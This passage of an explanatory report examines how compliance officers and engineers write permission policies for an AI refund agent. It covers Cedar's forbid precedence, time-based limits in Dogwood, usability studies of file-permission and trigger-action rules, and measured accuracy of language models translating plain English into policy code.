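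5. The Windows user therefore has to delete the group's deny rule or take Jana out of the group. Deleting the rule may give other members access to the handout, and removing Jana may change what she can do with other files.

Many people using the standard window stopped after step 2, believing they had finished. Under recency precedence, stopping there would have worked, because Jana's rule would be the newest. Under order precedence, the result would depend on where they put the rule in the list.

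### Separating the display from the method

Reeder and colleagues recruited 54 students in science, engineering and mathematics who used computers every day but had never been system administrators. Each student played a teaching assistant managing a file server with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Eighteen used the Grid with the specificity method, 18 used the Grid with the Windows method, and 18 used the standard Windows interface with the Windows method. A task counted as correct only if the final effective permissions met the goal and the student had made no unnecessary changes.

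In two of the six test tasks, the specificity method gave the right result without any extra work on the conflict. The Windows method did so in two others, and neither did in the last two.

| Task | Method that gives the right result by default | Grid, specificity method | Grid, Windows method | Standard Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles keeps his access to song lyrics after joining a group that is denied it | Specificity | 56% | 6% | 0% |
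| Lance loses access to everything in an administrative folder | Specificity | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Kent loses access to grades after a demotion | Windows | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Adria gets the same access to lecture notes as her fellow instructors | Windows | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana gets access to a handout | Neither | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo gets access to a homework file | Neither | 72% | 22% | 39% |
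| **All six tasks** | | **70.4%** | **41.7%** | **33.3%** |

Switching to the Grid while keeping the Windows method for resolving conflicts raised overall accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Changing the method on the Grid raised it by another 28.7 points. On these tasks, how the software combined rules mattered more than how it displayed them. This result is consistent with Salmon's success because Reeder and colleagues chose these six tasks specifically to create conflicts between rules.

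The experiment didn't test the specificity method with the standard window because that combination would have been too difficult to build. When people can't see effective permissions, the method might therefore help more or less than it did in the experiment. It would probably have helped with the Jana task, because the rule that many people added and then left alone would have worked.

A better display can even make a task harder under some methods of resolving conflicts. Only 11% of people who used the Grid with the Windows method solved the Jana task, fewer than with the standard window. Perhaps the Grid encouraged them to keep clicking on Jana's squares, which had no effect, when they needed to change a rule about her group. The groups of participants were small and Reeder and colleagues did not test this difference, so it may be chance. But the peer-reviewed version of the study, *More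 than skin deep* (2011), concludes that a system's underlying rules can cause problems "beyond the power of user interfaces to correct".

### When the better method leaves access open

The Kent task had the opposite result. Kent was a teaching assistant who could read and change the attendance and grade files for a choir class. The instructor has demoted him to student, so he should now have the same access as the other students. A rule denies the student group access to both files, but an older rule gives Kent individual access.

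Under the Windows method, the participant only has to move Kent into the student group, because the group's deny rule then overrides his personal permission. Under the specificity method, his personal permission still applies after the move because it is narrower than the group's rule. Only half of the people using the specificity method completed the task, although the Grid showed Kent's access in green. With the same Grid and the Windows method, 88% succeeded, a statistically significant difference.

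Some of the failures may have been unnecessary changes elsewhere in the policy. But a participant who only moved Kent would have left a demoted employee able to change students' grades. The Société Générale trader kept his old access rights in much the same way. Reeder and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such over-permissive errors and think that a display like the Grid makes it acceptable for many applications. Half the participants failed while using the Grid, so this seems optimistic for an organisation that handles money.

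In the Lance task, one rule denied Lance everything in the administrative folder, but another let one of his groups read the grade book inside it. The Windows method gave priority to the rule about the specific file, so here too he could still read it. None of the 18 people using the standard window completed this task correctly.

The overall averages depend on how often each kind of task comes up. On the Grid, the specificity method was on average 30 points less accurate than the Windows method for Kent and Adria, and about 58 points more accurate for the other four tasks. At those rates, the Windows method would be more accurate overall only if more than about two-thirds of an author's conflicts resembled Kent's and Adria's. Reeder and colleagues had no data on how often each kind occurs in practice. The averages also count every failure equally, even though a former assistant who can still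 edit grades is a more serious problem than a colleague who can't open a handout.

The students in the experiment had ten minutes of training, which taught them that effective permissions can differ from individual rules, but not how the software would resolve a conflict. A compliance officer could have more training. The tasks also lasted only a few minutes, so the students never had to return to a rule months later and work out why they had written it.

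### When any "forbid" beats every "permit"

These experiments tested file permissions, not AI agents, and the participants in the two Grid studies were students in technical subjects, so any lesson for a compliance officer writing agent policies is an inference. The comparison is still useful because designers of agent policy languages also have to choose how to resolve conflicts between rules. Cedar, the language used for the retailer's policy, has a strict form of deny precedence, with no equivalent of the Windows exception for a rule about a specific file.

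A little set notation makes the consequences clear. Let P be the set of tool calls that match at least one `permit` rule, and F the set that match at least one `forbid` rule. The set of calls that the policy allows is

A = P \ F

which means everything in P that is not also in F. A new `permit` rule makes P larger, but every call in F stays blocked. The only way to allow one of those calls is to make F smaller.

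On the six file tasks, Cedar's method would by default give the right result for Kent and Lance, where the aim was to deny access, and the wrong result for Charles, Adria, Jana and Pablo, where the aim was to allow it. If an author overlooked the conflict, all four errors would be over-restrictive, the kind people complain about.

The method also protects prohibitions from other people's rules. If the retailer's fraud team forbids refunds to accounts under review, no `permit` rule that an engineer adds later can undo it. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency shutdown rule that forbids every action by everyone, which works because it overrides every `permit` rule. Under specificity precedence, every narrower `permit` rule would override the shutdown rule, so the agent would keep issuing refunds during the emergency.

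Policy authors don't have to think about the order of Cedar's rules, because AWS has proved that Cedar reaches the same decision whatever order it evaluates them in. A compliance officer reading a Cedar policy only has to check whether any `forbid` rule matches, whereas someone reading a firewall's rules may need to know which come first.

### Exceptions to a prohibition

The drawback appears when the officer needs an exception. Suppose the fraud team is still reviewing a customer's account but is convinced that the customer returned an $80 kettle. To let the agent refund it, the officer writes a new rule permitting refunds that the fraud team has cleared. The new rule looks right, but it has no effect, because Rule 3 still forbids every refund to an account under review. The officer wrongly thinks the change is finished, as did the people who gave Jana her own permission.

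The exception has to go inside the prohibition:

```
// Rule 3, with an exception for refunds the fraud team has cleared
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.underFraudReview }
unless { context.input.fraudTeamCleared };
```

Rule 1 then permits the $80 refund, as long as an engineer has added the field `fraudTeamCleared` and made sure the model can't fill it in. Cedar's documentation uses the same pattern in a rule that forbids everyone except the owner from using a private file.

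This is easy with one prohibition, but if three `forbid` rules match the kettle refund, the officer has to find all three and add the exception to each. Some of them may belong to another team, which may not want the officer editing its rules. Under pressure from an angry customer, somebody may delete Rule 3 instead, which would let the agent refund every suspect account up to $200. Reeder and colleagues similarly say that Windows users who can't express the policy they want may settle for a more permissive one. Cedar's method avoids many over-permissive errors at first, but it may encourage some later, when people try to repair the policy. No experiment has compared these two effects.

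An author can avoid part of the problem by using `forbid` only for limits that should hold regardless of other rules. The retailer's $200 limit, for example, should not be a prohibition. Default deny already blocks a $450 refund until a manager approves it. If the officer had written "forbid refunds over $200" as a separate rule, Rule 2 could not allow the large refunds it was written to allow.

### Other methods for agent policies

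Some designers would go further and remove deny rules altogether. H-BRS's *simplify access control models*, a page of design advice from a German university, quotes an argument that deny rules add great complexity and achieve nothing that more elaborate groups could not. It cites email and Unix file permissions as systems that work without them.

The retailer could do this by deleting Rule 3 and adding "and the account is not under fraud review" to Rules 1 and 2. No two rules could then conflict, and the policy would allow whatever any single rule allowed. However, the officer would have to remember to include the fraud condition in every new refund rule. If one rule lacked it, the agent could pay suspect accounts. A single `forbid` rule covers every `permit` rule, including any added later. For a prohibition this important, the extra complexity of a `forbid` rule seems worthwhile.

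Specificity precedence would be difficult to transfer to agents. In the file experiments, every user belonged to known groups and every file sat in a folder, so the software could usually tell which rule was narrower. The retailer's rules depend on conditions. Rule 1 covers refunds up to $200 on any account, and Rule 3 covers refunds of any size on accounts under review, so they overlap but neither is narrower than the other. The method that Reeder and colleagues proposed would then deny the request, as Cedar already does. An agent system that adopted this method would therefore probably gain less than the file experiments suggest.

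A company can also make the method for resolving conflicts a setting. In NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated*, a configured priority determines whether a matching `forbid` rule wins. This gives administrators more flexibility, but anyone reading the rules also has to know how the priority is set.

### What a policy editor could show

The Grid would need changes before it could display an agent's policy. The cell for the support agent and the refund tool would be yellow, because under the retailer's original three rules the answer depends on whether the refund is $200 or less, whether a manager has approved it and whether the account is under fraud review. An editor could split the cell into one square for each of the eight combinations, three of which the policy allows. An officer could check eight squares in a minute, but each further yes-or-no question doubles the number,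 so a policy with ten questions has 1,024 combinations.

Displaying the decision may not be enough. Of the 18 people who used the Grid with the Windows method, 16 failed to give Jana access correctly, even though they could see that her squares stayed red. They needed to know that a rule about one of her groups was blocking her. So when the retailer's officer adds a `permit` rule for the kettle refund, a good editor would show that Rule 3 still blocks it and offer to add the exception to that rule. This could work, because more informative messages made administrators' repairs safer in the access-denied experiments.

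## Where do people go wrong with conditions, sequences and time?

A grid of combinations can show the officer what a policy does with one refund, but a series of refunds can do damage even when each is acceptable. For instance, the retailer's Rule 1 does not stop a customer from getting $450 back on order 17 as three refunds of $150. To prevent this, the policy has to depend on what the agent has already done, so the officer needs rules about order and time.

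### Five readings of a $200 limit

The limit "refund up to $200" leaves out which refunds to add together and over what period. Suppose one customer asks for five refunds of $150 over three days. No manager approves any of them, and a denied request doesn't count towards the total. The limit has at least five reasonable readings, each with a different result.

| Request for $150 | Per refund | Per order | Per customer per calendar day | Per customer in any 24 hours | Per customer, no time limit |
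|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 3:00 pm, order 17 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Monday 3:10 pm, order 17 | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Monday 4:00 pm, order 18 | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Tuesday 9:00 am, order 19 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Wednesday 10:00 am, order 20 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| **Total paid** | **$750** | **$600** | **$450** | **$300** | **$150** |

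The two daily readings sound alike, but a calendar-day limit resets at midnight, so a customer could receive $200 at 11:55 pm and another $200 ten minutes later. "Per day" could also apply to all customers together, so that one $200 refund in the morning would use up the agent's allowance until the next day.

### If-then rules at home

Many people who are not programmers already write rules that involve time, often for their homes. Researchers call it end-user programming when people write working rules for their own use. A common form is trigger-action programming, where each rule follows the pattern "if this happens, then do that", such as "if it starts raining, close the window".

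The format is easy to learn, but success depends heavily on the task. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 447 people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel. Participants wrote policies for smart homes, looked for undesirable patterns in sets of rules, and corrected faulty ones. In some scenarios over 90% wrote an appropriate policy, and in others nobody did. An average across such tasks would be a poor predictor of how well a compliance officer would do on any particular rule.

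Some mistakes come from the difference between events, which happen at a moment, and states, which last. "It starts raining" is an event, and "it is raining" is a state. Both fit naturally after the word "if", and Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, argue that rule-writing tools had neglected the distinction. They also distinguish actions that are over at once, such as sending an email, from those that take a while or stay in effect, such as turning on a light. In two user studies, they found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a given behaviour. For example, someone who writes "if it is raining, turn on the porch light" may expect the light to go off when the rain stops, although the rule contains no instruction to turn it off.

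Rules can also have too few triggers, the events that make the system check them. Suppose a rule should close the window when it is raining and nobody is home, but the system checks it only when rain begins. If the rain begins while somebody is home and that person then leaves, the window stays open. Nandi and Ernst (2016), in *Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes*, analysed 96 rules that users had written for their homes and found that 80% had too few triggers. Their software works out the missing triggers from the rest of the rule.

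The retailer's officer can't make this mistake in plain Cedar, because the policy engine checks every rule at every tool call and the officer has no trigger to choose. This is a good reason not to apply error rates from smart homes directly to agent permissions.

People cannot reliably find timing errors by reading rules carefully. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) reports an online study in which 153 people predicted what ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, involving program flow, timing, or mistaken expectations about how the system worked. For most of the classes, people found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour when it contained a bug, which is when a correct prediction would have exposed the problem.

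People's preferences are a poor guide to which wording will make rules clearer. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, 85 non-programmers tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But "when", like the vaguer "if", did not necessarily help them tell the two apart. The word doesn't always mark an event, since people also say "when a customer is angry" about a state.

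People can instead state the result they want and have software write the rules. AutoTap, a research system for smart homes, takes a statement such as "the window should never be open while it is raining" and writes rules that satisfy it or repairs existing ones. In a user study by its developers, novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote trigger-action rules themselves. That is encouraging for the compliance officer, because "no refund while an account is under fraud review" is a statement of this kind.

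### Sentences with an exact meaning

Some engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has a single mathematical meaning, so that both people and computers can use them. This works only if readers take each sentence to have that meaning. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tested whether they do for a language called HanforPL.

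They recruited participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, through their own contacts and people at a car manufacturer, and analysed the answers of 36. Each question consisted of a sentence and a diagram showing when two conditions, R and S, were true over about five seconds. Participants decided whether the behaviour in the diagram satisfied the sentence. The 68 questions covered 17 sentence patterns with four diagrams each, and software supplied the correct answers.

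The 26 people with no training in HanforPL answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the ten with some training answered 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have produced about 50%. Henkel and colleagues chose many diagrams to test unusual cases, so these averages understate how well people understand ordinary requirements. For the simplest pattern, "it is always the case that R holds", 99% of answers were correct. People had trouble mainly with a few phrases.

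| Wording | What the reader had to decide | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "if R holds, then S previously held" | Is one earlier period of S enough? | 78% and 89% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | May S be true without R? | 64% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | May S be true at the same moment as R? | 47% |
| "then S holds afterwards" | Must S follow immediately? | 42% to 53% |
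| "once R becomes satisfied" | Does it count if R was true from the start? | 11% to 17% |

On the middle rows, participants did little better than chance. On the last row they did much worse than chance, so most of them shared the same wrong interpretation. In HanforPL, R "becomes satisfied" only if it changes from false to true. When R was already true at the left edge of the diagram, participants seem to have assumed it had changed just before the diagram began.

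The retailer could have this problem with a sentence such as "once an account goes under fraud review, the agent may not refund it". If the software checks for the start of a review, it may miss an account whose review began last week. Rule 3 avoids this by testing whether the account is under review now. An author who means a state should therefore write a rule about the state, even if a sentence about the event sounds more natural.

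In the second row, more than a third of the participants made a familiar error in logic. They thought that S alone broke the rule "If R holds, then S holds as well", which forbids R without S but allows S without R. Someone reading a policy might similarly take the "if" in "the agent may refund if the amount is $200 or less" to mean "only if". With Rule 1 alone, that reader would be right, because default deny blocks every other refund. That reading of Rule 1 becomes wrong once Rule 2 permits larger refunds that a manager has approved.

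Even the language's designers made a mistake, giving one timing phrase two meanings. "R holds after at most 1 second" means that R must then stay true, but when the phrase follows an "if", R only has to be true briefly. Henkel and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to an oversight when the language was extended. Participants were right about 90% of the time when the phrase followed an "if". Without the "if", they split almost evenly between the two meanings, with 53% choosing the right one.

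Participants with more experience in formal logic scored much higher (a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). Experience with writing requirements was only weakly related to scores, and that relationship could be due to chance. Both the highest and the lowest scorers had rated their experience with requirements highly. A compliance officer probably has more in common with the six participants who had little or no training in logic. None of those six correctly answered one question about "afterwards", compared with 63% of the others. Six people are too few to support an estimate, but the result gives no reason to expect that familiarity with written rules prevents these errors.

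Henkel and colleagues suggest adding words such as "immediately" and "persistently" to the troublesome phrases. This should help where the current wording is unclear. It won't help as much with the error about "if", which they attribute partly to how people reason.

### Writing rules about time

Participants in that study only had to read sentences. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that writing is harder. It covers linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for rules about order and time that adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Over two years, Greenman and colleagues ran three written surveys and a round in which people explained their thinking aloud. They separately tested translating LTL into English, translating English into LTL, and judging whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Translating English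 into LTL, which is what a rule's author has to do, was the most common source of errors. Researchers in formal methods, robotics and related fields made similar errors to learners.

A short example shows how this can happen. The officer says "no refund until a manager approves", and an engineer writes

(¬refund) U approve

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula looks like a direct translation, but it has two faults. In LTL, "until" also requires that the second event eventually happens, so a conversation in which nobody wants a refund breaks the rule unless a manager approves something anyway. The formula also imposes no restriction after the first approval. Once a manager has approved one refund, the agent can issue as many as it likes.

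Experience with logic helps, as Henkel and colleagues found, but people who have it still make mistakes. Engineers can also get temporal rules wrong, especially if they have never used a notation for them.

### Adding up refunds in Dogwood

AWS designed Dogwood for rules of this kind. The engine keeps a record of events, and a rule can place conditions on that record in a block that begins `when temporal`. According to InfoQ, the engine looks up the answer to each of these conditions before it makes a decision, and adds the answer to the current request as an extra field. It then makes the decision the same way Cedar does.

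The main operators are `formerly`, for whether something happened earlier within a set period, `since`, for whether something has stayed true since an earlier event, and `count` and `sum`. Following the pattern of a budget rule published by AWS, the officer's limit could apply to each order like this:

```
// Rule 1, revised: refunds while the order's total is $200 or less
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___refund",
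  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (orderTotal: Long).
    (sum refundAmount for (refundAmount: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
          input.amount: refundAmount
        } && tp(t)))) == orderTotal
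    && orderTotal <= 200
};
```

The rule finds every refund request from the past 24 hours with the same order number as the current one, adds the amounts, and permits the refund if the total is at most $200. The variable `t` stands for the time of each request. Without it, the sum would presumably count three $150 refunds as one, and the customer could again get past the limit by splitting the refund.

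The total includes the request that the engine is currently checking. This is what happens with order 17:

1. The agent requests $150. The total is $150, so the rule permits the refund.
2. The agent requests another $150. The total would be $300, so the rule doesn't match and default deny blocks the refund.
3. The agent requests $50. AWS's documentation describes a denied call as an error event, not a request event, so the blocked $150 shouldn't count. The total is $200 and the refund goes through.

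The rule is a `permit` so that Rule 2 can still allow a larger refund with a manager's approval. If the engineer had copied AWS's budget example exactly, the rule would have been a `forbid` and would have overridden the manager's approval. That example also blocks a transfer that brings the total to exactly $3,000, so an officer who asked for "up to $3,000" would get a slightly stricter limit.

The revised rule settles some questions that the officer never discussed. For example, a refund approved by a manager counts towards the total, so after an approved refund of $450, the agent needs approval for even a $5 refund on the same order until 24 hours have passed. The retailer might want this or consider it absurd.

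### Limits per customer and per day

To apply the limit per customer, the engineer would replace the order number with a customer number. The refund tool would then need a customer number argument, and a model that entered a different number each time would never reach the limit. The engineer can prevent this by adding a second condition that an order-lookup tool recently returned the same customer number for the same order.

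Time is a harder limitation. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can look back no more than 24 hours, which rules out a limit with no end date. InfoQ reports that windows tied to the clock, such as a day that starts at midnight, are planned but not yet available. Rules can already refer to the current time of day, but this only restricts when the agent may act and doesn't total its earlier actions.

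The total also resets with each session, which is usually one conversation. The retailer could try to prevent this by reusing one session identifier for all of a customer's conversations, but AWS ends open sessions whenever somebody adds or updates a temporal rule, and the next session starts with an empty history. If the officer lowered the limit after a customer had received $200 that day, the customer's total would return to zero.

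A limit that must hold across conversations is safer in the payment system, which processes every refund. The system could keep a running total for each customer and reject any refund that would push the total over the limit. But the limit would then be outside the policy that the officer is supposed to be able to read and change, so the officer would depend on an engineer again.

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 and has since introduced an engine that runs locally. A company that runs Dogwood on its own machines also has to maintain the event history, because even a correct rule gives the wrong total when the record is incomplete. InfoQ's list of requirements for such a history includes trustworthy timestamps, proof of where each event came from, and storage that keeps customers' histories separate.

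### Requests, responses and approvals

The author also has to choose which kind of event to count. AgentCore records a request event when it authorises a call and a response event when the tool succeeds. Counting responses is risky, as AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers showed. Counting requests avoids that problem but can block legitimate refunds. If the engine permits a $150 refund and the payment system then fails, no money moves, but the request still counts. When the agent tries again, the total is $300 and the engine blocks the refund. The retailer has to decide whether it would rather occasionally block a valid refund or occasionally pay out too much.

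A rule could use `formerly` to permit a $450 refund if a manager's approval for that order arrived within the past hour. But the approval would remain valid for the whole hour, so the agent could issue the same refund again. AWS shows how to make an approval good for one use. The rule uses `since` to permit the payment only if no payment has been completed since the latest approval.

That rule has to check for completed payments. If it checked for requests, the current request would count as a payment since the approval, and the rule would never permit anything. But because it checks for completed payments, two refund requests sent at the same moment could both pass, since neither has finished. Another condition that counts refund requests for the order could stop the second one, but it would also block a refund that a manager had separately approved within the same period.

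A rule that requires approval from several people can mistakenly accept repeated approvals from one person. The officer might say that two managers must approve any refund above $1,000, and an engineer could write a rule that counts the approvals and requires at least two. AWS warns that `count` counts events, not people, so one manager who clicked "approve" twice would satisfy the rule.

### What a form could ask

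A compliance officer is unlikely to write or check the revised Rule 1 in Dogwood, and shouldn't have to. A form could offer a sentence with gaps to fill in: the agent may refund up to and including [amount], in total for each [refund, order or customer], within [any 24 hours, a calendar day or no time limit]. The form would then produce the code. The officer would have to choose between the readings in the table, and nobody could forget the variable `t` or confuse "less than" with "no more than". The form could also include a question about whether approved refunds count towards the total, and disable any option the engine can't enforce.

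Separate fields for "while this is true" and "after this happens" could reduce confusion between states and events if each had an example. The study of 85 non-programmers suggests that the wording alone might not be enough. AutoTap's results give some support to forms that ask for the desired outcome, but its users were configuring devices, not setting rules for payments that customers had reasons to manipulate.

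Even a good form wouldn't prevent other errors, which come from failing to imagine a sequence of events. The form can include a question about whether an approval is good for only one use, but only if its designer has thought of that problem. It can offer a choice between counting requests and counting completed refunds, but the officer can't choose sensibly without knowing that payments sometimes fail or that an agent can send two requests at once. A designer could set a safe default for common rules and explain it, but somebody would still need to work through what could happen under an unusual rule.

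The number of event sequences grows quickly with their length. If m kinds of event can happen in any order, there are mᵏ sequences of k events. With five kinds, such as a refund request, a completed refund, a failed refund, an approval and the start of a fraud review, there are 15,625 sequences of six events. Many of these are impossible or unimportant, but the rest are still too many to show in a grid.

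## How accurately can plain English be turned into enforceable rules?

A form can include only the questions its designer thought of. The compliance officer would have more flexibility writing rules in ordinary English for software to turn into code. Researchers have worked on this for about 20 years, and AWS now offers it as part of AgentCore.

### Restricted English

Early systems made the problem manageable by limiting or guiding what people wrote. SPARCLE, a research tool, let people write privacy policy rules in natural language. In *Evaluating Interfaces for Privacy Policy Rule Authoring* (2006), Karat, Brodie and colleagues tested it with 36 people who were new to writing privacy policies. Participants were more satisfied with guided than unguided writing.

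Other tools gave the author a template with gaps, such as "{Subject} can {Action} {Target}". A template prevents the author from forgetting one of those parts, but some rules don't fit it. *SoK* (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023) gives the example of an administrator who wants to let Bob use a computer between 9 am and 5 pm. If the template has no place for a condition, the administrator may leave the hours out, and Bob can then use the computer at any time. The same template would reduce the retailer's first rule to "the agent can issue refunds".

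A third approach accepted whole sentences, but only in a fixed grammar. In *Expressions of Expertness*, Inglesant, Sasse and colleagues describe a 2008 test of such a language for PERMIS, a system that controls access to shared scientific computing. A user could write "Managers and owners can print on LPT1", and the software converted the sentence into a policy. The 17 participants were scientists and library computing staff who were good with computers but were not security specialists. Each wrote a policy for a small database with three roles, including clerk and analyst.

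Fifteen of the 17 participants produced an accurate, working policy within 45 minutes and ten attempts. Those 15 averaged about 27 minutes and five attempts. This is a good result for beginners, but they worked from a written list of requirements, so they did not have to decide what the policy should be.

Many of the participants' errors were harmless. The grammar required a preposition after every verb, as in the unnatural "Owners can read from Name", and the software rejected sentences without one. It also rejected any name they had not defined, which was tedious but caught spelling mistakes. A more serious error was to treat the whole database as one resource, although analysts were supposed to see only dates of birth and postcodes. The professors who spoke of "the application" as a single thing made a similar mistake.

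The PERMIS language could not yet fully handle conditions, so the test included none. A rule with a $200 limit, which is a condition, would have been harder than anything the participants wrote.

### From a sentence to code

A language model can accept English without a fixed grammar. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) describe a system that uses one to write rules in Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine called Open Policy Agent. Applied to the retailer's policy, with Cedar in place of Rego, its main steps would look like this:

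1. **Extract the parts.** The model splits the text into separate rules and lists the parts of each. For "the agent may refund up to $200", the decision is allow, the actor is the support agent, the action is refund, the resource is an order, and the condition is that the amount is at most $200.
2. **Match them to the schema.** "Refund" becomes the tool `Refunds___refund`, and "amount" becomes the field `context.input.amount`. The officer's second sentence needs the field `managerApproved`. If the schema has no such field, the software should stop and report the problem.
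3. **Generate the code.** The model writes Rule 1. Other software checks that the code is valid and sends any errors back to the model.
4. **Test it.** The software makes up a request that the rule should allow, such as a $150 refund, and one that it should deny, such as a $450 refund. It then runs both.

The last step can miss errors made in the first because Prose2Policy derives its tests from the list made there. Suppose the officer writes that the agent may refund a customer's own orders up to $200, and the model leaves out the word "own". The tests will then check the amount but not who placed the order, so the rule will pass even though it lets one customer collect a refund for another customer's order. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge the risk of such shared errors and plan to generate the tests separately.

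### How many rules passed their own tests?

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave Prose2Policy 485 statements from an existing collection of access rules. It accepted 389 as clear enough to translate and translated 371 of these into valid code. Of the 371, 82.2% allowed the request they were supposed to allow and 98.9% denied the one they were supposed to deny.

The second figure is less impressive than the first, because a policy that blocks everything would score 100%. The first depends heavily on the tests, and fell to 62.1% when a fixed procedure wrote them instead of a language model. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of the failures on poor tests for complicated policies, not on the policies themselves. They may be right, but if so, the pass rate partly measures the quality of the tests.

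The percentages also exclude the statements that the system rejected or failed to turn into valid code. The 305 policies that passed the first kind of test are 63% of the original 485 statements.

In a second paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared a more elaborate version of this process with a single prompt that only told the model to translate the rule. They ran both on Anthropic's Claude, using 372 statements chosen from the same collection, each with a labelled actor, action and resource. A policy counted as correct if it was valid code, passed an automated style check, and gave the right answers on both kinds of test. The step-by-step process got 50.3% of the policies right, and the single prompt got 15.3%.

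Most of the difference came from statements for which the single prompt produced no code. It produced policies for 77 of the 372 statements, while the step-by-step process produced 206. On the 77 statements that both translated, the scores were much closer, at 90.9% and 74.0%.

Rejecting an unclear sentence is often better than guessing, but rejecting a prohibition may let the agent do too much. Rejecting a permission means the agent can do too little, and somebody will complain. The step-by-step process rejected 166 statements, even though every one was labeled with an actor, an action and a resource.

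Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also examined how the two methods handled three features of the 77 statements that matter for security.

| Feature of the requirement | Policies with it | Wrong or missing, single prompt | Wrong or missing, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibition | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Ownership, such as "their own records" | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Status, such as "pending" | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The single prompt therefore mishandled five of the eight prohibitions (62.5%). This is a warning about a type of error, but eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate of how often it occurs. The zeros in the last column also need context, because the step-by-step process includes a check that searches the English for words about ownership or status and sends the policy back if the code has no matching condition. The result shows that a check can catch an omission its designer anticipated, but not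 how many other kinds of condition the model drops, such as time limits, which Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy have yet to cover.

### What a missing prohibition allows

When the model mishandled a prohibition, it often wrote only this line:

```
default allow := false
```

The line denies the request unless another rule allows it. It looks like a prohibition and behaves like one if nobody adds another rule.

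Suppose the model translates the officer's third sentence, "no refund for accounts under fraud review", this way. The software tests the translation by requesting a $150 refund for an account under review. The engine denies the request because no rule allows it, so the translation passes. The retailer then combines the translation with Rules 1 and 2. Because Cedar already denies by default, the new line adds nothing, and the combined policy still lacks the fraud-review restriction.

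| Refund to an account under fraud review | Manager approved | Intended decision | Decision without Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | no | Deny | Allow |
| $450 | no | Deny | Deny |
| $450 | yes | Deny | Allow |

In the earlier notation, the policy should allow P \ F, the calls that match a `permit` rule but no `forbid` rule. Without Rule 3, it allows all of P. The omission therefore adds

P ∩ F

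to what the agent can do. These are the refunds to suspect accounts that are for $200 or less, or that have a manager's approval. Rule 1 also treats each refund separately, so a suspect customer with enough orders could collect $2,000 in ten refunds.

The same $150 test would have exposed the error if the software had run it on the whole policy. Tests of single rules can miss the error, and some apparently did. Only three of the 77 policies generated with the single prompt failed the test in which the request should have been denied, so at least two of the five faulty prohibitions must have passed it.

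### Checking every possible request

A few tests can't cover every request. For a stricter measure, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, used a solver, a program that can determine whether a statement about a policy holds for all possible requests. They gave language models 375 English requirements, each with a Cedar schema, and compared the resulting policies with a list of checks. An existing tool, AutoCedar, had generated the checks. There are three kinds, which for the retailer might be:

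- **A ceiling**, or something the policy must never go beyond. The agent must not refund an account under fraud review.
- **A floor**, or something the policy must always allow. The agent must be able to make any refund of $200 or less to an account that is not under review.
- **A liveness check**, which requires at least one request of some kind to succeed. At least one refund above $200 must be possible with a manager's approval.

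A policy counted as correct only if it was valid Cedar and passed every check, usually seven or eight of them. The models had one attempt and no feedback.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Cedar code | 97.9% | 100% |
| Individual checks passed | 68.7% | 72.8% |
| Policies that passed every check | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Failed checks for allowing too much | 35.7% | 39.6% |
| Failed checks for allowing too little | 20.3% | 12.4% |

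The last two rows show the share of each kind of check that the models failed. Both models almost always wrote code that a computer would accept, but about two-thirds of their policies allowed or blocked something they shouldn't have. The models failed a larger share of the checks for allowing too much than of the checks for blocking too much. Customers are less likely to report errors of the first kind.

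Zhou and colleagues give an example of a translation that permits too much. Finance managers can make payments only in business hours, and only against approved invoices unless they are using the company's network. A natural translation has one rule for the normal case and another that permits payments from the company's network. The exception was supposed to remove only the need for an approved invoice, but the second rule also leaves out the business-hours condition, so a manager on the company's network could pay an unapproved invoice at 3 am.

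A reader could also take "unless" to apply to both restrictions, which would make the translation right. Zhou and colleagues reworded the full requirement to make every case explicit before printing it. Some of the failures may therefore be different readings of an unclear sentence rather than mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues left GPT-5.5, an older model, out of their main comparison because it wrote the English requirements and helped generate the checks. Only 82.9% of its policies were valid, but 38.1% passed every check, a higher share than for either newer model. It may have passed more often because the checks followed its own reading of the requirements. People and a language model reviewed only a sample of the scenarios to see whether the checks matched the English.

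### Can better models or better wording help?

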